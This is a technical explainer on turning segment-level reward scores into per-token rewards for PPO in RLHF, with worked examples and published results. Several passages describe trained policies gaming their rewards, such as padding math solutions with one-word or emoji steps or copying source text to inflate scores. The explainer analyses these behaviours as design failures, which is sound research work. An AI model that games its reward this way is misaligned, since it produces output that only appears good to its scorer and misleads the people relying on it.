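# Turning Segment Rewards into Per-Token Training Signals for PPO

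## What PPO needs for each token and what a segment reward supplies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to give text a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its text scores higher. Many researchers have used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for that last stage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented PPO for control problems such as simulated robots and Atari games.

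The usual reward model gives one score to a whole response. Some newer ones score each phrase or sentence, so a good answer with one false sentence can lose points at that sentence. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained language models on such scores in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, as did Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. But PPO takes one reward per token (a word or a fragment of a word), so a score for a six-token phrase has to be converted into six rewards, and PPO doesn't specify how.

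### Writing as a sequence of token choices

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt plus everything written so far is the state, the next token is the action, and one complete response is an episode. The only randomness is in the draw, because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

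The process uses three models. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a fixed copy of an earlier version, usually the one from just before reinforcement learning, after supervised training on example answers. The reward model supplies the scores. It is typically trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a loss that pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. That loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. This is one reason many implementations normalize the scores before using them.

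Treating each token as a separate decision is a modelling choice that some researchers dispute. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that when only complete responses receive a reward, partial texts have no true rewards, and it is simpler to treat the whole response as a single action. That premise doesn't hold for segment rewards, because some points in the middle of the text do carry a reward. Yin and colleagues treat each segment as an action in their notation (their t counts segments), but they still give PPO a list of token rewards.

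### The usual reward vector

A policy that chases the reward model's score alone will find text on which the reward model is wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

total reward = R − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, R the reward model's score, π the policy's probability for the response and π_ref the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that it keeps the policy from becoming too predictable and keeps the text within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, they asked annotators only about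 style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

This penalty breaks up into tokens without any further decision. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum, with one term per token:

kₜ = log π(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)

where yₜ is the token at position t and sₜ the text before it. Suppose the policy gives a token probability 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.20. Then kₜ is log 1.5, about 0.41, and with β = 0.05 the charge comes to about 0.02. Swap the two probabilities and the charge becomes a bonus of the same size. Single tokens can go either way; it is only on average, over text that the policy itself samples, that the charge cannot be negative.

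The reward model's score doesn't break up like this. It is one number for the whole text, and the standard convention puts all of it on the last token. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the resulting reward for each token as

rₜ = −βkₜ for every token before the last
rₜ = R − βkₜ for the last token

For a twelve-token response with a score of 1.1, the first eleven per-token rewards contain only KL penalties, and the twelfth is 1.1 minus its own KL penalty. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) describes existing open-source PPO code as working this way, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the usual method.

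If a reward model's training loss compares outputs only at the end token, its outputs at earlier tokens can't be used as segment rewards, even after subtracting a mean. Most reward models are language models with a numerical output in place of the vocabulary, so they can compute a number at any position, but this loss doesn't tie the earlier numbers to the quality of the text up to that point. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) prints the outputs of a reward model trained this way for one short summary. They range from −7.04 to −4.47 over the first six tokens, and the output at the end-of-sequence token is 0.65. The paper reports the same pattern in every response inspected, with outputs almost always negative before the end.

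A response cut short by the length limit has no end-of-sequence token, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends scoring only at the end-of-sequence token and giving overlong responses a penalty instead of a score. Ivison and colleagues use a large negative number such as −10.

### From rewards to an update

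PPO first converts these rewards into a return-to-go for each token, which is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. A discount factor γ can shrink later rewards, but Ziegler et al., Ivison et al. and Ahmadian et al. all set γ = 1, which leaves a plain sum.

With a response-level reward and no discounting, the returns-to-go from the first and tenth tokens both include all of R and differ only by the KL penalties in between, so the return gives almost no information about which token was responsible for the score. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) call this the credit assignment problem in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* and describe it as a key difficulty in reinforcement learning. With a discount factor below 1, the final reward shrinks on its way back to the early tokens, and *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance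 for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) points out that the signal there can then consist mainly of future KL penalties.

The standard remedy is a value function, which predicts the return-to-go from the text so far. In practice it is another neural network, often initialized from the reward model's weights, that outputs a number at every position. The advantage is the difference between the actual return-to-go and this prediction. If the value function predicted 0.8 before a token and the return-to-go was 1.1, the simplest estimate of that token's advantage is +0.3, and PPO should make the token more likely in that context. If the prediction had been 2.0, the estimate would be −0.9, and PPO should make the token less likely.

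Most implementations refine that subtraction with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which sums the value function's step-by-step prediction errors from the token onward, giving less weight to errors further ahead.

PPO then changes the probability of each token in the direction of its advantage, and limits how much a single batch of responses can change it. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Before the first update ρ equals 1. For each token, PPO maximizes

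min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces any ρ outside the interval with the nearer end of it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which makes the interval 0.8 to 1.2.

For a token with A = +1, the expression rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1.2, then stays at 1.2. With A = −1, it improves as ρ falls and stops improving once ρ reaches 0.8. If updates on other tokens have pushed ρ up to 1.5 for a token with A = −1, the two candidates are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still depends on ρ, so the update still lowers the token's probability. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move ρ too far in the right direction but still lets the update correct a move in the wrong one.

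The denominator of ρ is the token's probability under the policy that generated the current batch, and that policy changes during training. Ahmadian and colleagues state explicitly that it is not the reference model, but the formula in Ivison and colleagues' appendix uses the reference model there. PPO as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues defined it has no reference model in the ratio. In RLHF, the reference model enters through the KL penalties in the reward vector.

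### What a segment reward model returns

A segment reward model takes a prompt and a response already cut into segments, and returns one number per segment. Wu and colleagues use several models, each of which takes the whole response as input when scoring a segment. One scores sub-sentences for irrelevance or repetition, another scores sentences for factual errors, and a third scores the entire response for missing information. Yin and colleagues use a single model whose score for a segment depends on that segment and the text before it. They train it on preferences between whole responses, by averaging the segment rewards in each response and requiring the preferred response to have the higher average.

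Either way, the reward model produces too few numbers for PPO. A twelve-token response split into three segments gets three scores, but PPO needs twelve rewards, one for each token. A score of −0.5 for a two-token phrase indicates that the phrase was poor in its context, but not which token was responsible. Yin and colleagues' training loss contains only segment totals, so any division of a total among the tokens fits the preference data equally well.

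The scale of segment rewards is also a problem. Implementations normalize response-level rewards using the mean and standard deviation of scores for complete responses. Yin and colleagues argue that these statistics are wrong for a phrase near the beginning of a response, so they use statistics that depend on the segment's position.

A less obvious mismatch is that PPO maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, while Yin and colleagues trained their reward model so that the average would track people's preferences. If three segments have raw rewards that average 0.4, adding a fourth worth 0.2 lowers the average to 0.35, so the response is worse by the reward model's standard. But the sum rises from 1.2 to 1.4, so PPO would favour the addition. Normalization reduces this mismatch as well as tidying the numbers, because once the typical reward is subtracted, an ordinary extra segment adds roughly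 zero. The coefficient β, which balanced the KL penalties against a single score in earlier work, now has to balance them against several.

### The order of operations

Yin and colleagues' algorithm does the conversion in a fixed order, which in outline runs as follows.

1. Sample a complete response from the policy.
2. Cut it into segments and score each one in its context.
3. Normalize each segment reward.
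4. Assign the normalized rewards to tokens.
5. Subtract the KL charge βkₜ from every token's reward.
6. Compute advantages, and the targets from which the value function will learn.
7. Update the policy and the value function, often with several passes over the same batch.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm also computes rewards first, then advantages and value targets, and then runs an inner loop of updates. That loop keeps the rewards and advantages fixed and recomputes only the policy's probabilities and the value function's predictions.

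The order of several of these steps affects the result. If normalization comes after the rewards are distributed to the tokens, subtracting a mean of 0.3 at each token takes 1.8 in total from a six-token segment and more from a longer one, regardless of quality. Normalizing after the KL penalties are added would rescale them too, so dividing by a standard deviation of 2 would have the same effect on them as halving β. The KL penalties must also be added before step 6 if a token's advantage is to reflect the later drift it leads to. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no value function, usually puts the penalty directly into the loss instead, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF.

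Step 4 is also easy to get wrong in code. Lambert lists placing a reward at the wrong position among the bugs that let training run normally while the model learns the wrong thing. Typically, the code puts the score at the end of the padded array instead of on the last token the model generated. With a segment reward model, the code can misplace a reward for every segment, rather than just one per response.

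### A twelve-token example

A 12-token response with three segments, of 2, 4 and 6 tokens, makes the choices easier to compare. After normalization, the segment rewards are −0.5, +1.0 and +0.6, and γ = 1. The segments might be a clumsy opening, a phrase that answers the question, and a longer, moderately useful elaboration.

Final-token placement puts each segment's whole reward on its last token and zero on the others. Even split divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens, so −0.5 over two tokens gives −0.25 each, +1.0 over four gives +0.25 each, and +0.6 over six gives +0.1 each. The table compares both methods with a response-level reward that has the same total. All three rows show rewards before the KL step, which subtracts the same βkₜ from all three entries in a column.

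| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Response-level reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.1 |
| Final-token placement | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Even split | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

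Every row sums to 1.1, so the total reward is the same in each, but the returns-to-go differ. Ignoring the KL penalties, the return from token 3 is 1.1 with the response-level reward, which still includes the penalty for the clumsy opening even though token 3 comes after it. With either segment method the return is 1.6, because the −0.5 went to an earlier token or tokens. The return from token 4 is still 1.6 under final-token placement, but it is 1.35 under even split, because token 3 received a quarter of the second segment's reward.

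## Placing the reward on a segment's final token

Final-token placement treats each segment as the usual convention treats a whole response. Wu and colleagues wrote it as one formula for the reward at every token. With reward models numbered i and segments numbered j, it reads

rₜ = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[t = T(i, j)] · wᵢ · Rᵢ(x, y, j) − βkₜ

Here Rᵢ(x, y, j) is the score that reward model i gives to segment j, wᵢ is a fixed weight for that reward model, and T(i, j) is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when t is that position and 0 otherwise, so the double sum adds up only the segment rewards that belong on token t. Most tokens receive no segment reward and keep only their KL penalty. If a single reward model treats the whole response as one segment, the formula reduces to the usual reward vector, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026)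 describes in the same way.

A segment's reward goes on its last token rather than its first so that every token in the segment gets credit for it. With γ = 1, a reward counts in the return-to-go of its own token and every earlier one, but not of later ones. If the +1.0 in the twelve-token example were on token 3, where the second segment starts, the returns from tokens 4, 5 and 6 would be 0.6 instead of 1.6, because those three of the segment's four tokens would get no credit for it.

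### Several reward models on one list of tokens

The position T has two indices because each reward model can split the response differently. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the relevance model scores each sub-sentence, the factuality model scores each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole response. The first two are classifiers whose reward is +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error", while the completeness model can output any number. The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

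The last token of a response always ends a sub-sentence, a sentence and the response itself, so it receives all three rewards. The earlier twelve-token example can also be scored with these three models. Tokens 1 to 6 form one sentence, with a comma after token 2, and tokens 7 to 12 form another. The relevance model penalizes the opening, the factuality model detects an error in the second sentence, and the completeness score is 0.4.

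| Weighted reward | Token 2 | Token 6 | Token 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Factuality | none | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Completeness | none | none | +0.12 |
| Sum | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.08 |

The other nine tokens get zero. Token 12 gets −0.08, which looks about average even though the sentence is false, because the relevance and completeness rewards nearly cancel the penalty for the factual error. PPO uses only the sum, but the error still lowers it by a full point, since token 12 would have received +0.92 if the sentence had been true. A value function that has learned to predict a return between the two will therefore give the false sentence a negative advantage. Unlike the other two rewards, the completeness reward is part of the return-to-go of all twelve tokens, as a response-level reward would be.

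Because the rewards are added together, their weights determine how far a policy can offset a low score on one reward with a high score on another. Wu and colleagues varied the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed. As they lowered it from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2, the average length of the trained model's answers rose from 74.9 to 98.7 to 109.6, and the share of sentences that the factuality model passed rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. Their explanation is that the relevance model penalizes background material, and a model that quotes less from the source passages makes more factual errors.

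The pass rates also help explain the answer lengths. Before reinforcement learning, the factuality model passed 74.9% of sentences, so an extra sentence added about 0.749 − 0.251 ≈ 0.5 on average, or +0.25 after weighting. The relevance model passed 51.3% of sub-sentences, so an extra sub-sentence added almost nothing on average. At these rates, the factuality reward alone gives longer answers a higher total. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the average length on their development set rose from 96.7 before training to 179.3, and the answers copied large amounts of text from the passages. With all three models, the average length was 101.8.

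### A score for the text so far is not a score for the segment

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran into a much worse version of this problem with mathematics. They used a process reward model that scores each step of a worked solution between 0 and 1. They put each score at the end of its step, added a reward for a correct final answer, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO. It ended up less accurate than the same model trained with only the correct-answer reward. Its solutions filled up with tiny steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one case, the sensible steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and a step consisting of the word "nothing" scored 0.13. Even that low score was positive, so it added to the total return, which reached 146.42.

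The problem with those rewards was their values, not their position. Every step had a positive score, so each added step increased the total reward.

Another difficulty is that many scorers evaluate all the text up to the end of a segment, not just the segment itself. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a response 0.1 after one sentence, 0.7 after two and 0.7 after three, because the second sentence contains an insult. If the code penalizes each sentence by the toxicity score at its end, the harmless third sentence receives a penalty of 0.7 for the insult in the second.

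Wu and colleagues avoided this in their detoxification experiment by rewarding each sentence with the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. (Toxicity is bad, so the subtraction runs backwards.) If the empty text counts as 0, the three sentences get −0.1, −0.6 and 0, which is what one would want. For a scorer where higher is better, the score difference for segment j is

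dⱼ = Sⱼ − Sⱼ₋₁

where Sⱼ is the score at the end of segment j and S₀ is the score before the response starts.

The segment rewards in the twelve-token example could have come from such a scorer. If the score starts at 0, falls to −0.5 after token 2, climbs to 0.5 after token 6 and ends at 1.1, the differences are −0.5, +1.0 and +0.6. Adding them gives

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) = S₃ − S₀ = 1.1

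Every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final score and the starting score are left. The starting score depends on the prompt alone. Score differences with equal weights therefore add up to a response-level score, give or take a constant for each prompt, however many segments there are. Splitting a sentence in two or padding the response with empty steps doesn't raise the total unless it raises the final score. (The theory of potential-based shaping covers the general case.)

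The returns-to-go do change, because from any token in segment j the remaining differences add up to the final score minus Sⱼ₋₁, the score the text had reached when the segment began. At token 7, the return-to-go is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, whereas a response-level reward would give 1.1. Subtracting Sⱼ₋₁ does part of a value function's job by removing credit for text written before the segment. This is particularly useful in critic-free training, which has no value function and computes advantages directly from the returns.

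Gao and colleagues used the same cancellation to discourage padding. Their Delta method drops the last step's score, since the reward for a correct answer covers that step, and replaces the others with differences between adjacent steps' scores. An alternative, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scored 0.9 gets 0 and the "nothing" step gets −0.37, so no step can get a positive reward. Both methods consistently stabilized training across models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

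### When most differences are zero

In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) wanted to shorten the long reasoning that models produce before answering mathematics questions. They scored the reasoning without a reward model by cutting it at words such as "however" and "wait", having the model finish its answer several times from each cut, and taking the fraction of correct answers as the score for the text so far. They rewarded each step with the change in this fraction, because the fraction itself can't be negative and so would never penalize a useless step. The rewards for the final answer and for correct formatting both went on the response's last token, and every other token that wasn't a step boundary got zero.

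But a correct solution often needs several steps before the accuracy changes, so most of the differences were zero. That leaves the policy with nearly as little guidance as a response-level reward. To address this, when a step changes the accuracy by less than a small threshold, Yue and colleagues give it a discounted copy of the next large change, if one occurs within a fixed number of steps.

This fills the gaps, but the copied rewards don't cancel when summed. If the accuracy goes 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, the plain differences are 0, 0 and 0.6, which total 0.6. With a look-ahead discount of 0.9 per step, they become about 0.49, 0.54 and 0.6, which total about 1.63. A solution that takes more steps to reach the same jump in accuracy now gets more reward, up to the limit of the look-ahead window. Output in the tests was much shorter at about the same accuracy, so this may not matter much in practice,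 but the method loses the guarantee from plain differences that extra steps alone can't raise the total reward.

### Learned weights for the differences

This assumes that the scorer produces meaningful scores for unfinished text. A toxicity classifier can reasonably score half a response, but an ordinary response-level reward model can't, because its training loss uses only the score at the end of the response.

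Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, trained a reward model to score sentences. Each sentence's score is the difference between the model's outputs at the start and end of the sentence. They combine these scores into one score for the response, then fit it to people's choices between whole responses using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two responses' scores into a probability that a person prefers one to the other.

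Adding up the differences would make the reward model an ordinary response-level model, with no constraint on its scores in the middle of a response. The sum is the final score minus the starting score, and the starting score is the same for two responses to one prompt, so the loss would depend only on the final scores. Averaging doesn't help, because it only divides the same sum by the number of sentences.

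Qiu and colleagues instead let an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns how much each sentence should count, set the weights. Suppose it gives the three segments of the example weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The response's score is then

0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58

and rearranging the terms shows what has changed:

0.3 × S₃ + (0.5 − 0.3) × S₂ + (0.2 − 0.5) × S₁ − 0.2 × S₀ = 0.58

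The intermediate scores no longer cancel. They now contribute to the number that is trained to match people's preferences, so training partly constrains them. The strength of this constraint depends on how unequal the weights are. If two neighbouring weights are equal, the score between them drops out of the loss again.

The drawback is that the response now has two possible totals. If the code puts the plain differences on the boundary tokens, PPO maximizes their sum, 1.1, which is not the quantity trained on the preference data. If it puts the weighted differences there (−0.1, +0.5 and +0.18), the total is 0.58 and matches the training loss, but it depends on the intermediate scores as well as the final one. A policy could then gain by placing its best material where the weights are large.

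A more recent method, *S2T-RLHF* (2026), keeps the total fixed by splitting a single response-level reward among the sentences, in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. If the reward is 1.1, the clumsy opening could get a very small part of it but never −0.5, because a sentence's reward can't have the opposite sign from the response's reward. *S2T-RLHF* uses the shares to scale a response-level advantage instead of putting them on boundary tokens.

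### Finding the boundary token

Segment boundaries come from the text, but rewards go on the policy's tokens, so the code has to compute T(i, j). Wu and colleagues split responses into sentences with spaCy, a language-processing library, and then split the sentences at commas and semicolons. Their relevance model reads the question and the answer with a separator marker before each segment, and its output at each marker is its prediction for the segment that follows. These markers are not in the policy's output. The policy also divides words into tokens differently, because it is a different kind of model with its own vocabulary.

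A token's position in the scorer's input therefore doesn't reliably give its position in the policy's output. Both contain the same response text, so the end of a segment can be matched by counting characters. In the response "It boils. Then it cools.", the first sentence ends at character 9. If the policy's tokens are "It", " boils", ".", " Then" and so on, the third token covers character 9 and gets the reward. The scorer's tokens might be a marker, "It", " bo", "ils" and ".", so the full stop is its fifth token. Code that reused position 5 would put the reward on the policy's fifth token, " it", in the middle of the next sentence.

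A single token may contain both a full stop and the line break after it, so the reward has to go on the token that covers the segment's last character, even if that token extends past the segment. Some sentence splitters strip spaces, which shifts every later offset unless the code refers back to the original string. Retokenizing the decoded text may also produce different tokens from the policy's, because the policy can write a word as two tokens where the tokenizer would use one. It is safer to compute each original token's character range when decoding.

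Placing a reward one token late is nearly harmless, but placing it one token early can be worse. Suppose the +1.0 for tokens 3 to 6 lands on token 7. The returns from tokens 1 to 6 are unchanged, and only token 7's return is wrong, at 1.6 instead of 0.6. If the score depends only on the text up to token 6, a good value function can learn to predict the misplaced reward before token 7 and subtract it. If the +1.0 lands on token 5 instead, token 6 gets no credit for it, even though token 6 may be the word that made the phrase a correct answer. No value function can restore that credit, because the reward comes before the policy chooses the word. A boundary past the end of the response is worse still, because the code may silently drop the reward. In the example, losing the last reward would cut the total from 1.1 to 0.5.

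When rewards are score differences, the segment boundary also determines where the code reads the score. In the example, reading it slightly early might give 0.2 instead of 0.5 at the end of the second segment. The differences would then be −0.5, +0.7 and +0.9. The mistake moves credit from one segment to its neighbour, but the total is still 1.1.

When two of Wu and colleagues' annotators marked errors in the same answer, they rarely chose the same span of words. But they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence contained an irrelevance or repetition, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The reward models therefore judge sub-sentences and sentences rather than the marked spans.

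### Detoxification with one reward or several

Wu and colleagues' cleanest comparison is on detoxification. They trained GPT-2 large, an older language model, to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. One version received a single reward per continuation, equal to 1 minus its toxicity, and the other received a score difference after each sentence. Both used the same toxicity classifier. The toxicity figures below take the worst of four continuations for each prompt and average over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower means more fluent. Results for the trained models are averaged over three runs.

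| Model | β | λ | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | n/a | n/a | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per response | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards gave less toxic text than the single reward, with almost no loss of fluency, and toxicity fell faster during training. The sentence rewards for a continuation add up to a constant minus its final toxicity, and the single reward is 1 minus the same toxicity. The two versions were therefore maximizing essentially the same total, and differed in when the reward arrived.

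The two versions also differed in the settings in the table. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both and picked ones that gave similar perplexity on development data. This is a fair procedure, but it left the response-level version with a KL penalty (β) three times as strong. They report that a stronger penalty lowers perplexity and raises toxicity, so some of the toxicity gap could come from β. The fluency gap can't easily come from β, because the sentence-level version had lower perplexity despite its weaker penalty. Continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so each had room for only a few sentence rewards.

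### Question answering

The question-answering results are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained the same T5 model in two ways, once with their three reward models and once with a single reward model trained on preferences between whole answers. With the three reward models, 81.6% of sentences passed the factuality model and 51.3% of sub-sentences passed the relevance model, compared with 78.1% and 48.2% with the preference model. These percentages overstate how well the three-model version did, because it was trained on the same scorers.

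The human judgments don't have that problem. On completeness, annotators preferred the three-model version in 19.5% of comparisons and the preference version in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. On overall quality, they preferred the three-model version in 30.5% and the preference version in 24.5%. That lead is modest, but the preference version came out behind even though it had trained directly on overall preferences.

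Wu and colleagues suggest that more specific and localized signals may explain the advantage. But the reward models also differed in accuracy. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of its test pairs and the preference model in 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%. They were judging different things, and completeness may simply be easier to judge. Still, a policy trained on a better reward would probably do better even if all the reward arrived at the end.

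### Better scores or better timing

The same doubt applies to the results of Qiu and colleagues. Their sentence-level reward model beat a response-level one by 2.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and their method beat all the baselines on AlpacaEval, which compares how models respond to instructions.

RewardBench tests the reward model without training a policy, so the gain there does not depend on when a policy receives its rewards. The lead on AlpacaEval could therefore come from better reward model scores as much as from the timing of the rewards.

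The two sets of experiments change how many rewards a response gets or which model the rewards come from, but never which token within a sentence carries the reward, so neither isolates the effect of placement. A direct test would hold the segments and their scores fixed and move only the reward. The ablation by Yin and colleagues, which includes a final-token condition, comes closer to this.

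## Spreading the reward across a segment's tokens

Final-token placement is one of many ways to divide a segment reward. Each of them amounts to a choice of weights in

rₜ = wₜ · Rⱼ − βkₜ

where Rⱼ is the normalized reward of the segment that contains token t, and wₜ is the token's weight. Final-token placement sets the weight to 1 on a segment's last token and 0 elsewhere. If nⱼ is the number of tokens in the segment, the alternatives are

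- even split: wₜ = 1/nⱼ for every token
- repetition: wₜ = 1 for every token
- uneven weighting: any weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1 within the segment

The table applies them to the twelve-token example, before the KL step. The last row uses invented weights: 0.8 and 0.2 in the first segment, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 in the second, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in the third.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Total |
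|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| Repetition | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 6.6 |
| Uneven weighting | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.06 | 1.1 |

Repetition raises the total from 1.1 to 6.6. The segments contribute −1.0, +4.0 and +3.6 instead of −0.5, +1.0 and +0.6, because each score is now multiplied by the number of tokens in its segment. The phrase that answers the question still contributes slightly more than the elaboration, but a seven-token elaboration with the same score would contribute more, at +4.2. Under repetition, a policy can therefore increase its total reward by lengthening its good segments and keeping its bad ones short.

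Repetition is less sensitive to where the segment boundaries fall, though. If the software had cut the second segment into two halves that each scored +1.0, their total reward would still be 4.0 under repetition. Under an even split, it would be 2.0, twice the uncut segment's total.

### An even split adds no information about single tokens

An even split gives no more information than final-token placement, because all the numbers that replace the zeros in a segment come from one score. Suppose token 5 is the name that answers the question and tokens 3, 4 and 6 are filler. Each of the four gets +0.25, and each would still get +0.25 if token 3 had been the name and the segment had scored the same. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their split rewards are still segment-level, unlike those of a token-level reward model, which evaluates each token separately.

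The returns-to-go for tokens 3 to 6 are 1.6, 1.35, 1.1 and 0.85, but this decline reflects only the order of the tokens. Token 6's return includes only a quarter of the segment's reward, even if that token earned all of it. A boundary error that puts a reward one token too early causes a more severe version of the same problem.

Yin and colleagues spread the reward anyway because some of their segments were long. They cut the text wherever the entropy of the starting model's next-token probabilities exceeds a cutoff. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible, so new segments start where the next token is hard to predict. Some segments ran to around twenty tokens. Placing the reward only on the final token would put about nineteen zeros before it in such a segment, and they worried that PPO would learn inefficiently, as it does from one reward at the end of a response.

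Twenty may be an underestimate. As the cutoff varied from 1.75 to 2.25, the average segment in the trained models' responses ranged from 10 to 22 tokens, so at the top of that range many segments must have been longer than twenty. The main experiments with the Phi models used a cutoff of 1.75, where the average was near 10, so repeating a segment's reward on each of its tokens multiplies the total reward by roughly ten.

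### Yin and colleagues' main experiment

Yin and colleagues trained three models: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini Instruct, with 3.8 billion parameters, and versions of Phi-3.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B that had received only supervised training. For each, they initialized the reward model, value function and reference model from that model's weights. They trained the reward models on preference-700K, a collection of public preference datasets. They then ran PPO on UltraFeedback prompts using OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, with one sampled response per prompt and β = 0.01.

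Two of the baselines came from changing the entropy cutoff. With a cutoff of 1,000, no new segment ever starts, so the reward model gives one score to the whole response. With a cutoff of 0, every token is a segment. Another baseline split the text at punctuation. Yin and colleagues call these pieces sentences, but many are clauses because the splits include commas and colons.

Yin and colleagues tested the trained policies on three benchmarks in which another language model judges the responses. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and reports how often the judge prefers the policy's response to a reference response. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate that corrects for length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult queries and compares the policy with an early version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations and scores responses out of 10. The researchers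 name GPT-4o as the judge, although for AlpacaEval they also specify the benchmark's GPT-4 Turbo annotator.

In the Phi-3-mini results below, the first and third columns are win rates in percent, and the second is the average response length on AlpacaEval.

| Rewards during PPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Characters | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.89 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
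| One per response | 27.05 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| One per sentence | 25.56 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| One per segment, split evenly | 31.05 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| One per token | 27.82 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 7.58 |
| Response-level model scoring segments | 14.39 | 691 | 11.1 | 6.61 |
| Segment model, one reward per response | 27.15 | 2,079 | 30.9 | 7.38 |

Segment rewards gave the highest scores on all three benchmarks, with responses only slightly longer than those from response-level rewards. They also gave the highest scores on all three with the other two starting models. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the Phi-3.1-mini policies scored 19.39 with response-level rewards, 22.48 with token rewards and 26.19 with segment rewards. The Llama-3-8B policies scored 21.20, 23.84 and 25.11, so segment rewards had a much smaller lead over token rewards.

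Each row from "one per response" to "one per token" used its own reward model, so differences between these rows could come from better scores, better timing, or both. The last two rows help separate these effects. When a response-level reward model scored segments, PPO left the policy worse than before, with answers less than half as long. The answers may have been so short because each extra segment lowered the total reward. This would happen if the model's outputs before the end of a response were mostly negative, as Huang and colleagues found for another such model, and stayed negative after normalization.

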